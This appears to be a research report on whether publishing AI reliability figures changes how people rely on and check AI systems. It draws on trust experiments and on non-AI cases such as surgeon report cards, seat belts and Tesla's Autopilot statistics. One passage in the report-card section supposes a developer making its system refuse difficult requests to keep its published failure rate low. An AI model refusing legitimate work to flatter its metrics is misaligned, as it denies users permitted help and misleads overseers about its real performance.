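Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,994 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person looked at 40 real speed-dating encounters and predicted whether one of the two daters wanted to see the other again. After each prediction, they saw a machine learning model's prediction and could change their answer. The researchers told some people nothing about the model's accuracy and told others it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of earlier speed daters.

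Yin and colleagues built four models that scored differently on 500 other speed daters but made the same predictions for the 40 encounters in the experiment. This let them show every participant the same encounters and predictions while keeping all four stated accuracy figures true.

The study's most sensitive measure was the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements with the model in which the person then adopted its prediction. Over the first 20 cases, stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in this measure. People who were told 90% or 95% switched more than people who were told 60%, 70% or nothing, with few clear differences within either group, so the response looked more like a step than a steady slope. Paying some participants an extra ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

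In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) used the same task with 1,224 people and added a confidence score to each prediction. In the groups whose model was right in 55% of the first 20 cases, stating an accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised switching by 5.5 percentage points, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Higher confidence scores made people think the predictions were more likely to be right, by 7.2 points, but had no reliable effect on whether people followed them. An overall accuracy figure can therefore influence people even when they have more specific information about each answer.

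Even a small effect of 5.5 points could matter where people catch most failures. In the made-up system, where people catch 80% of failures, a 5.5-point drop in that share would raise uncaught failures from 0.29% to 0.37% of tasks, an increase of more than a quarter. Nobody knows whether the effect would be the same size outside speed dating.

An effect of this size is also far too weak to make republished figures swing back and forth. Switching rose by about 0.18 points for each point of stated accuracy. Even if every prediction were wrong and every extra switch let an error through, the rate of uncaught errors would change by less than a fifth of a point for each point of stated accuracy, well below the limit of one. But 0.18 is an average over a 30-point gap, and the step between 70% and 90% in the earlier experiment suggests that the response is steeper at some accuracy levels.

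In both experiments, the researchers chose the tasks, so a high accuracy figure could change how readily people accepted an answer but not which tasks they used the AI for.

### When experience contradicts the figure

After the first 20 cases, Yin and colleagues showed each person their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. For the remaining 20 cases, stated accuracy explained 1.4% of the variation in switching, down from 6.1%. People who had been told the model was 70% accurate no longer differed detectably from those who had been told 90% or 95%.

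In a second experiment, with 757 people, some saw a model that had been right every time and others saw one that had been right 55% of the time. Whether the stated accuracy was 60% or 90% still affected people who had seen the perfect record, but had no detectable effect on those who had seen the poor one. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated figures were 50% and 90%, and the difference affected even people who had seen a 55% record. Yin and colleagues suspect that the wider gap made the effect easier to detect. A poor record probably reduces the effect of a high stated accuracy but doesn't eliminate it.

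The pattern that best fitted how individuals changed their minds was that they compared the model's record with their own and trusted the model more if it had done better. This pattern did not hold for a model whose record fell far short of its stated accuracy.

In the experiments above, a screen told people how often the model had been right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond without that information. In its first experiment, 123 students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for an assigned answer. For each student, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong in the first four conversations. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much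 the students had come to rely on it.

Across the experiments, people who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, so people relied on the wrong assistant at least as much as on the right one. A separate group averaged 47% on the questions, which had two options each, so people had little chance of spotting errors by themselves.

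Jones and colleagues did not state any accuracy figures, but their results suggest that an outdated figure would do the most damage where users are least likely to discover errors. Someone who asks an AI system to explain a tax rule may never find out that the explanation is wrong, whereas a programmer who runs the tests soon discovers that the system's code is wrong and can discount the published figure accordingly.

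### Figures that differ from what people expect

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, compared people who knew an AI system's accuracy with people who did not. Their 545 participants read transcripts from a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one tells the truth. Each participant guessed who was genuine in five transcripts, then saw the guesses of a system built on GPT-4 and could switch to them. Participants earned a $3 bonus if their final guess was correct on one transcript drawn at random.

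The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI system was right in one, two or three of the five, and they told roughly half of the participants how many it got right.

| AI accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in people's own accuracy, hidden | Change in people's own accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
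| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

Only the 5-point loss and the two gains of about 10 points were statistically significant. Disclosing accuracy protected people from the worst system, mainly by making them ignore it more often.

Participants who had no figure guessed, on average, that the system would be right about 60% of the time. That explains why disclosing an accuracy of 60% changed almost nothing, while disclosing 20% or 40% reduced reliance. A figure seems to change behaviour to the extent that it differs from what people believe, so a developer who announces the failure rate people already assumed may see no response.

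No group in this experiment received a figure that was better than expected, which is the case where publication would encourage more use. The disclosed rate also described exactly the five transcripts in front of participants, so they did not have to judge whether it applied to anything else, as readers of a published figure must.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people use AI advice when its stated confidence is too high or too low. They asked 126 people to say whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time in every group. Each piece of advice came with a confidence score, and the scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group. People adopted the advice 57% of the time when the scores were accurate, 70% when they were too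 high and 40% when they were too low. The advice improved people's accuracy by 11.9 points with accurate scores, 7.2 points with inflated scores and 6.5 points with scores that were too low. Only 26% of the people who saw inflated scores recognised that they were too high.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 126 people, told them beforehand whether the scores were too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback during ten practice tasks. This time, 74% of those shown inflated scores recognised that the scores were too high. They accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice, and their gain of 8.0 points was not detectably better than 7.2. They also trusted the system's accuracy less, although it had not changed.

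Confidence scores affected behaviour much more here than in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, perhaps because Li and colleagues gave people no overall accuracy figure at the outset. A score attached to one answer is also only roughly comparable to a published failure rate. But the second experiment is discouraging for publishers who hope to correct an outdated figure by adding a warning, because the warning moved people from one kind of mistake towards another.

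Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to see why. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI system when the two disagree:

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

Here $y^{H}$ is the person's own answer, $y^{AI}$ is the system's answer and *a* is the final decision. People can lose accuracy because *γ* is too high or too low, or because they follow the system on the wrong occasions. For example, two people might each follow the system in half of their disagreements with it, one when it is right and the other when it is wrong. An overall accuracy figure can help people choose a sensible *γ*, but not identify which answers to trust.

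### Carrying beliefs from one task to another

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) had 240 people use one simulated AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The system's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. People whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, participants revised their estimates about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, requires. Their estimates predicted whether they accepted the system's output.

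Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard, which is debatable because a system that is good at one thing may well be better than average at another. The risk comes from the two findings combined, since someone who starts a new task with too high an estimate will also be slow to lower it.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, built a theory around this kind of inference. An ordinary evaluation weights each question *x* by a fixed share of use. They replaced that share with *h(x|f)*, the share that people give to question *x* when the model is *f*, so that performance in use becomes

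$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

where *t* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the usage mix again, except that it now depends on what people believe about the model.

A better model can perform worse in use if people misjudge what it can do. In Vafa and colleagues' example, one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose users correctly give the first model only arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. The second model then fails on a third of its questions, while the first never fails. Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any two models where one correctly answers every question the other does, as long as neither is always right or always wrong.

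In a survey by Vafa and colleagues, each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. They call the link between the observed answer and the revised belief the *human generalisation function*. They collected 18,972 responses, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, on subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles.

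For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore used an algorithm that learned, in stages, which pairs were likely to change beliefs, and asked about those more often. They trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, on the responses. It distinguished pairs that changed beliefs from pairs that did not with a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A baseline that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. BERT predicted that people would change their beliefs 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

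Some of the inferences were badly wrong. After seeing Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, calculate an economic quantity correctly, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong. It also solved one football puzzle about players swapping positions but failed another with almost the same wording.

Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's predictions in place of human beliefs and compared them with the actual answers of eight language models on 500 random pairs of questions. Their score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. They varied the weight on wrong answers to represent users who need to be 50%, 90%, 95% or 99% sure before relying on a model.

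| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored the best of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues attribute this to people becoming too confident in a large model after a few impressive answers, and then relying on it where it fails.

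The evidence for that last step is weaker than the theory. GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by only 0.013 in the final column, and the score doesn't account for how often each model is wrong. At the 99% setting, the score is almost exactly people's average doubt about the answers a model gets wrong. For both models, people would give those answers slightly more than a 60% chance of being right.

Suppose a strong model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and a weak one gets 500 wrong, and people give those wrong answers a 62% and a 61% chance of being right, respectively. If people rely on answers in proportion to their confidence, they accept about 62 wrong answers from the strong model and 305 from the weak one, even though the strong model has the worse score. The data therefore suggest that people are slightly worse at anticipating a more capable model's errors, but not that GPT-4 fails more often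 on the work people choose for it.

The survey also measured beliefs rather than choices, since respondents did not use a model themselves. They saw a single answer from an unnamed model, whereas a published score summarises hundreds or thousands of answers. Vafa and colleagues add that the function may differ between people and may change as the public learns more about AI. They tested models from 2023, and people who have used language models every day since then may draw different conclusions.

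### Letting people choose the tasks

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing people a figure and then letting them choose. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five of them wrong. The errors fell on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then saw a summary that included the error rate, and bid for the chance to use the tool on each of a series of new diagrams. A correct diagram earned them 50 cents, so a higher bid meant they expected the tool to succeed.

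Anthis and colleagues had registered four hypotheses beforehand:

- More errors would lower bids. This held, with average bids of 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors.
- Errors on easy diagrams would lower bids more than errors on hard ones. This failed, since the averages of 23 and 25 cents were not reliably different.
- The difference between easy and hard errors would grow with the number of errors. This failed too.
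- Making errors on easy diagrams would be at least as damaging as making two more errors on hard ones, within a margin of five cents. This held for three easy errors against five hard ones, but narrowly failed for one against three.

People bid less after seeing more errors, but only slightly. Someone who did not mind risk and expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen would bid up to 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids fell by 6 cents. Part of the reason may be that participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so their bids also reflected how well they expected to do that.

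The failure of the second hypothesis is some evidence against the idea that people readily notice where a system is weak. Participants may have assumed that the tool had the same error rate on every kind of diagram, whichever kind it had got wrong. But all four hypotheses concern average bids, so they don't address whether people moved their bids from the diagrams the tool handled badly to those it handled well, which is the change in usage mix that matters for a published figure.

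Other experiments let people choose whether to use AI without showing them any accuracy figure. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,691 people took part in three studies of simple tasks such as adding two numbers. People with a free choice used an AI chatbot for 47% of tasks, although a separate group had predicted 33%. They also expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5.

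In the third study, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with or without the chatbot. When both groups could then choose whether to use it, those who had just used it chose it for 44.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others. Using a chatbot can therefore lead people to use it more, even without new information about its reliability. If use rises after a developer publishes a reliability figure, habit may explain some of the rise.

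*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) offers a useful way to record whether people would check an AI system's output. Its 56 volunteers watched videos, judged an AI system's answers to questions about them, and then decided what they would do if they needed a summary of a similar video. They could reject the system, use it and check the output, or delegate the job completely. These options capture both whether people would use the system for a new task and how much they would supervise it, but the volunteers had no details of the model and no accuracy score.

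No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown people a benchmark score or reliability figure and then let them choose which tasks to give the system. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give random groups different true figures for the same system, as Yin and colleagues did, offer everyone the same range of easy and hard work, and record what people delegate, what they check and how often the result is wrong. Until someone does this, there is no experimental estimate of the share of hard tasks people delegate, which rises in the made-up examples as the published failure rate falls.

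### Stakes, repetition and organisations

Participants in Yin and colleagues' first experiment could earn at most $4 in bonuses, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. The researchers warn that their finding about stakes may not extend to doctors making life-or-death decisions. Higher stakes could make people check more carefully whatever the figure, which would weaken the feedback. They could also make people look harder for reassurance and give a good figure more influence.

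The stated accuracies in these experiments are also low by current standards, ranging from 20% to 95%. On Gray Swan's cheating test, the best AI agents fail 0.8% of the time and middling ones 8.0%. Readers might ignore this difference, since people who heard 90% and people who heard 95% behaved much alike, or they might notice that one rate is ten times the other. Their response could depend on whether the publisher reports successes or failures, which none of these experiments compared.

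Each participant saw one stated figure in one session, sometimes followed by one summary of the system's record. No participant saw a figure that had changed because of earlier users' behavior. The experiments therefore estimate at best a single step of the response function. They cannot show whether trust builds over successive announcements, or whether people who have stopped checking start again after a bad figure. That would require records that follow the same users over months.

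Each participant also decided only for themselves. In a hospital or a company, a few managers often choose the AI system, decide which work it does and set the rules for checking it. One manager's reading of a figure can then change thousands of tasks at once, and sudden jumps like this make it hard to find a figure that will be correct once published. But a large organisation can test a system on its own work before adopting it. If its managers behave like the participants who saw a model's record for themselves, the published figure will matter less to them after the trial.

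## Natural experiments with published safety figures and safety devices outside AI

Governments have published safety figures to millions of people for years at a time, a scale no laboratory experiment can match. Some did so on a fixed schedule and others only in certain states, so researchers could compare outcomes with and without the figures. Researchers can make similar comparisons using rules that require seat belts and other safety devices, to see what people do when they feel better protected.

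### Death counts on Texas road signs

From August 2012, the Texas Department of Transportation showed the year's road death toll on electronic highway signs for one week each month, before a regular meeting of the state's transportation commission. One message read "1669 deaths this year on Texas roads". Officials hoped the messages would make drivers more careful.

Hall and Madsen (2020), in *Can behavioral interventions be too salient?*, used the schedule to test this. They compared crashes on the 10 km of road after each of 886 signs with crashes on the same stretch, at the same hour and on the same day of the week, in the other weeks of that month. They adjusted for rain and public holidays, and subtracted any difference between the equivalent weeks from January 2010 to July 2012, before the campaign began.

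There were 1.36% more crashes in display weeks, but the signs showed the count for only about 19 minutes of each hour in those weeks and about one minute in other weeks. Allowing for this, Hall and Madsen estimated that displaying the message raised crashes by 4.5% to 7.9%, depending on when they counted the display week as starting. The version published in *Science* in 2022, whose abstract Medical Brief reprints, gives 4.5%. Crashes did not rise on the roads leading up to isolated signs, where drivers had not yet seen a message.

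Hall and Madsen think that a large death toll on the signs distracts drivers. Consistent with that, the extra crashes involved several vehicles and were concentrated on complex, busy roads. Crashes also rose most when the number was largest. The effect fell by 11 percentage points between January, when the signs showed the previous year's total, and February, when the count restarted. At the lowest counts, the messages seem to have reduced crashes. The messages probably did not work by changing drivers' beliefs about danger, because drivers who treated the count as evidence of risk should have been more careful when it was larger.

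The Texas study also considered whether drivers had expected an even higher death toll and relaxed when they saw the actual one, which is the kind of reassurance that matters for AI reliability figures. But the effect faded within a few kilometres of each message, and the messages still had an effect after five years, when they told drivers little that was new. The study is therefore good evidence that publishing a figure can change the outcome it describes, but almost no evidence that reassurance is the cause.

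Hall and Madsen estimate that the messages cause roughly 2,600 additional crashes and 16 additional deaths a year in Texas. For the number of deaths, they assume that fatal crashes rose by the same percentage as other crashes, which they could neither confirm nor rule out from the data. Sixteen is less than 1% of the 1,669 deaths in the example message, so publishing the death count barely changed it.

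### Surgeon report cards

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both hospital and surgeon figures in November 1992. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied the effects of these "report cards" by comparing changes in the two states with changes in the rest of the country. They used the records of older patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme, from 1987 to 1994.

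A surgeon can decline to perform a bypass, so publication may change who has the operation. But hospitals admit nearly everyone who arrives with a heart attack. Dranove and colleagues therefore followed all heart attack patients as well as those who had bypasses. They measured how ill patients were by how much hospital care each patient had used in the previous year.

After publication, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were on average 3.7% to 5.3% less ill than before, relative to those in other states, while heart attack patients showed no such change. A heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 13.1%, and all of the increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before.

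Among sicker heart attack patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, compared with a base rate of 9.4%, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about 0.5 points from 5.5%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not change significantly in another.

The published figures would have suggested the opposite, because deaths within a year among bypass patients fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall to surgeons operating on healthier people, which this report calls a change in the usage mix. Earlier researchers had taken a similar fall in New York as evidence of better care.

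Only two states published figures, so anything else that changed heart care there at the same time could distort the estimates. The main findings held when Dranove and colleagues used only three neighbouring states for comparison, although the increase in hospital spending was no longer statistically significant. The study also covered only the first few years, before hospitals had much time to improve.

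Doctors' own accounts are mixed. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, but other surveys found little effect on decisions. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) concludes from this study and one other that report cards affect patient selection only when they are public.

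### Who chooses the cases

Report cards led surgeons to take easier cases, whereas the fear with AI is that a good reliability figure will lead people to give a system harder work. Whether a published figure leads to easier or harder cases depends largely on who chooses the cases and who suffers if the figure gets worse.

Surgeons choose their patients and have reputations at stake. Dranove and colleagues give three reasons why they might avoid sick patients even when published death rates account for how ill patients were (risk adjustment). Surgeons know things about their patients that the adjustment misses. Weak surgeons are harder to distinguish from good ones if both operate on healthy people. A few unlucky deaths can ruin a reputation, while a few lucky survivals do much less to improve it.

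Users choose which tasks to give an AI system, but the published reliability figure affects the developer's reputation. A user who gives the system a hard task gains if the system completes it and loses little if the developer's next figure is worse.

The same study suggests that patients and the doctors who refer them also responded. After publication, the average severity of illness among bypass patients fell by about 17% at non-teaching hospitals but stayed roughly constant at teaching hospitals. Among heart attack patients, average severity, measured by past spending, rose by about 14% at teaching hospitals. This fits with the sickest patients seeking out the best hospitals, much as users might take their hardest tasks to the AI system with the best figure. But Dranove and colleagues used teaching status as a stand-in for quality, so they did not show that patients followed the published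 scores.

An AI developer whose failure rate in real use is public might avoid hard cases, as surgeons do, by making its system refuse difficult requests or by selling it only for routine work. If users brought harder tasks at the same time, the two changes could cancel out and leave the overall failure rate the same.

How easily a provider can improve a figure by avoiding hard cases also depends on what the figure counts. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness instead of by operation, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that surgery there shifted towards healthier patients. A hospital cannot lower the death rate among all its heart attack patients by declining to operate on some of them. But these report cards used less detailed medical records, and California's took effect only in 1994, so they may just have had less influence.

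### Car safety rules and anti-lock brakes

People may take more risks when they feel better protected, an effect researchers call risk compensation. In the 1960s the United States began requiring seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, padded dashboards and other safety features in cars. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* and in a journal article that year, argued that drivers had responded by driving more dangerously. The article's most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that the rules had "not affected the highway death rate", meaning that the whole safety gain had disappeared.

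Peltzman had no comparison group of similar drivers without the rules. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) explains that he projected death rates forward from the years before regulation, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the number of young drivers. He then estimated the rules' benefit as the gap between the projected and actual rates. If something outside the model was making roads more dangerous in the late 1960s, effective rules could have looked useless. Peltzman also found a shift in deaths from drivers to pedestrians and more crashes that damaged property, both of which reckless driving would explain.

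Later researchers who used similar methods did not find that riskier driving cancelled the whole safety gain. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, extended the data to 1981 and controlled for more factors, including car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some compensation, but the increase in pedestrian and cyclist deaths was much smaller than the number of lives saved inside cars. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no compensation.

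A trial with Munich taxis had a much better comparison group. Aschenbrenner and Biehl's *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes how researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to otherwise identical cars with or without anti-lock brakes. These brakes stop a car's wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour in 1985 and 1986.

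Taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than those without, though the difference was not statistically significant. According to Vrolix, their drivers went faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and more often forced other road users to take sudden action. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated. One was inattention among people who felt safer, which is also a concern with partly automated cars. Another was overestimating how much safety the brakes provided in certain conditions, which is similar to applying a reliability figure to work it does not cover.

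Taken at face value, the Munich accident rates imply that drivers lost the whole benefit of the brakes. But the trial involved professional drivers in one city, and it could have missed a small remaining benefit. The researchers also had no direct measure of how many accidents the brakes would have prevented if everyone had driven as before.

Broader crash statistics for anti-lock brakes are also disappointing, although changes in driving may not be the only reason. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, reported that an apparent rise in single-vehicle crashes almost cancelled out the advantage of cars with these brakes. Evans and Gerrish, in a study of two-vehicle crashes summarised by Vrolix, found that cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to hit the vehicle ahead on wet roads but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The increase in being hit from behind could occur without reckless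 driving, because a car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react. On dry roads, the same cars were 23% more likely to hit a moving vehicle ahead, which is better evidence that their drivers were taking more risk.

### Seat belts

Seat belts allow a clearer test because they protect only people inside the car. If drivers who wear them become careless, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should die. Cohen and Einav (2003) applied this test in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, using data from the 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. States passed seat belt laws in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had just adopted a law with changes elsewhere.

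Some earlier researchers compared belt use with deaths and concluded that belts encouraged dangerous driving. Cohen and Einav point out that people are more likely to wear belts when they expect danger, which can make belts look harmful even if they save lives. They therefore looked only at changes in belt use that resulted from the new laws. They reproduced some of the earlier evidence of compensation, but with this correction they found no significant effect on deaths outside cars.

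Each one-percentage-point increase in the share of people wearing belts saved about 136 lives a year. Raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save roughly 1,500 to 3,000 lives, depending on the statistical model, well below the government's estimate of 5,536. The government may have overestimated how much belts help. Less careful driving by people wearing belts is a less likely explanation, because it would also have killed more people outside their cars.

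*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the study and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%. Most versions of the analysis again showed no effect on people outside cars, though a few that gave more weight to populous states suggested that drivers compensated somewhat by taking more risks.

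Other researchers have found a clearer effect. Vrolix reports that Evans and Graham, using US data from 1975 to 1987, estimated that belt laws reduced deaths inside cars by about 8%. They also found that pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7% and cyclist deaths by 14.3% in states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else. But in Cohen and Einav's data, about 5,000 people a year die outside cars, compared with 35,000 inside them. An 8% fall in deaths inside cars would therefore save 2,800 lives a year, while even a 14.3% rise in all deaths outside cars would add about 715 deaths, roughly a quarter as many.

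| Safety measure | Comparison | Result | Share of safety gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car safety rules (Peltzman) | Death rates projected from earlier years | No effect on the death rate | All |
| US car safety rules (Crandall and Graham) | Similar method, with more years and factors | Some extra pedestrian and cyclist deaths | Some, but far from all |
| Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis | Randomly assigned taxis without them | Slightly more accidents, not significant | All, but imprecisely measured |
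| Seat belts (Cohen and Einav) | States and years without a new law | 136 lives saved per point of belt use | None detected |

Drivers may respond differently to better brakes and seat belts because of what they notice and gain from each. Better brakes change how a car feels under hard braking and make it easier to drive fast or follow closely, while a seat belt doesn't change how the car handles. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, a study of taxis on the road to Oslo airport, supports this explanation. Drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car ahead at a gap of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without. The researchers concluded that people compensate more for devices that prevent crashes than for those that reduce injuries.

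*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One racing drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, especially when a crash became less likely to kill them. From 1963 to 1973, safety changes on average left the number of driver casualties unchanged. This is unlikely to be a universal rule, because racing drivers have an unusually strong reason to respond to extra safety by driving faster.

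### Protection and belief

A safety device changes how well people are protected, and may also make them feel safer. A reliability figure can change only what they believe. Suppose a device would prevent a share *s* of harm if people behaved as before, and that feeling safer leads them to take a share *b* more risk. Harm, relative to its earlier level, is then

$$(1-s)(1+b)$$

Cohen and Einav cite laboratory evidence that seat belts prevent 40% to 50% of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents. If belts prevent 45% of these deaths and people respond by taking 10% more risk, deaths still fall by 39.5%, so only about an eighth of the gain is lost. People would have to take 82% more risk to lose all of it. Publishing a reliability figure without making the system safer provides no such protection, so the same 10% response increases harm by 10%. The extra risk may still be worthwhile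 if it lets people do more valuable work.

The reassuring evidence on seat belts therefore applies only partly to AI reliability figures. It suggests that people don't automatically offset every safety improvement by taking more risk, but it doesn't show that a small change in behavior in response to a reliability figure is harmless.

Publishing a better figure for a better model is more like introducing a safety device, because the model becomes more reliable at the same time as users come to believe it is. If an update halves the made-up system's failure rate on hard tasks from 10% to 5%, its overall failure rate falls from 1.45% to 1.20%, as long as 5% of tasks are still hard. The share of hard tasks would have to rise to 11.25% to bring the overall rate back to 1.45%.

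Vrolix describes four conditions, proposed by Hedlund, that make compensation more likely: people notice the safety measure, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behaviour, and they are free to do so. Many AI users meet the last two, since checking output takes time and they often decide for themselves how much to do. It is less certain that they notice the figure. A driver can feel better brakes, but someone can use an AI system every day without seeing its failure rate.

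The seat belt studies also show how usage records can mislead. If people check an AI system's output most carefully when the work is difficult, the records may show more failures where there was more checking. A simple comparison could then make checking look useless or even harmful, just as belts seemed to cause deaths. The Texas solution of alternating weeks would not work well for a figure that changes beliefs, because people who read a failure rate one week will remember it the next.

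## Crash statistics for assisted and driverless cars

Car makers also publish crash rates for cars that partly or fully drive themselves. With a driver-assistance system such as Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers and controls its speed, but a person must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. Drivers decide where to switch the system on and how closely to watch, so a reassuring crash rate could change how each driver uses it. Waymo's taxis have no driver. The company and its regulators decide which roads the taxis may use, so a crash rate could change how the taxis are used mainly by influencing those decisions.

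### The 40% figure for Autosteer

In May 2016, a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in a crash in Williston, Florida. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, investigated and reported on 19 January 2017 that it had found no defect. It also reported that the crash rate of the Teslas it had studied "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". Autosteer is the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. According to Electrek, the rate fell from 1.3 to about 0.8 crashes per million miles, counting only crashes in which an airbag inflated.

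Fortune (2017) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the sentence the same day. Bloomberg ran the headline "Tesla's Autopilot Vindicated With 40% Drop in Crashes". NHTSA explained in a footnote that it had counted all miles before and after Autopilot was installed, whether or not the driver had switched it on, so the figure did not compare driving with Autopilot to driving without it. The Robot Report quoted NHTSA's list of ways drivers might misuse the system, which included distracted driving and use "outside preferred environments and conditions".

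After another fatal Autopilot crash in March 2018, Tesla again told the public that the US government had found that Autopilot reduced crashes by as much as 40%. Stanford CIS (2018), an internet law centre, pointed out that NHTSA and Tesla had both kept the underlying data from public view. In May 2018 the agency contradicted Tesla. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that NHTSA had made only a "cursory comparison" to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which might have justified a closer look, and "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology". Tesla had cited a quick check for signs of a defect as evidence that Autopilot made driving safer.

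### The missing miles

Quality Control Systems Corp., a statistics firm in Maryland, asked NHTSA for the data in February 2017. The agency refused because it thought publication would harm Tesla's ability to compete, and released the data only in November 2018, after the firm sued. The firm published its findings in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

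Comparing crash rates before and after Autosteer was installed requires each car's mileage at installation. The records lacked this figure for most of the 43,781 cars.

| Mileage records | Cars | Crashes before | Miles counted before | Crashes after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Readings on either side, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
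| Only a reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| No reading near installation | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

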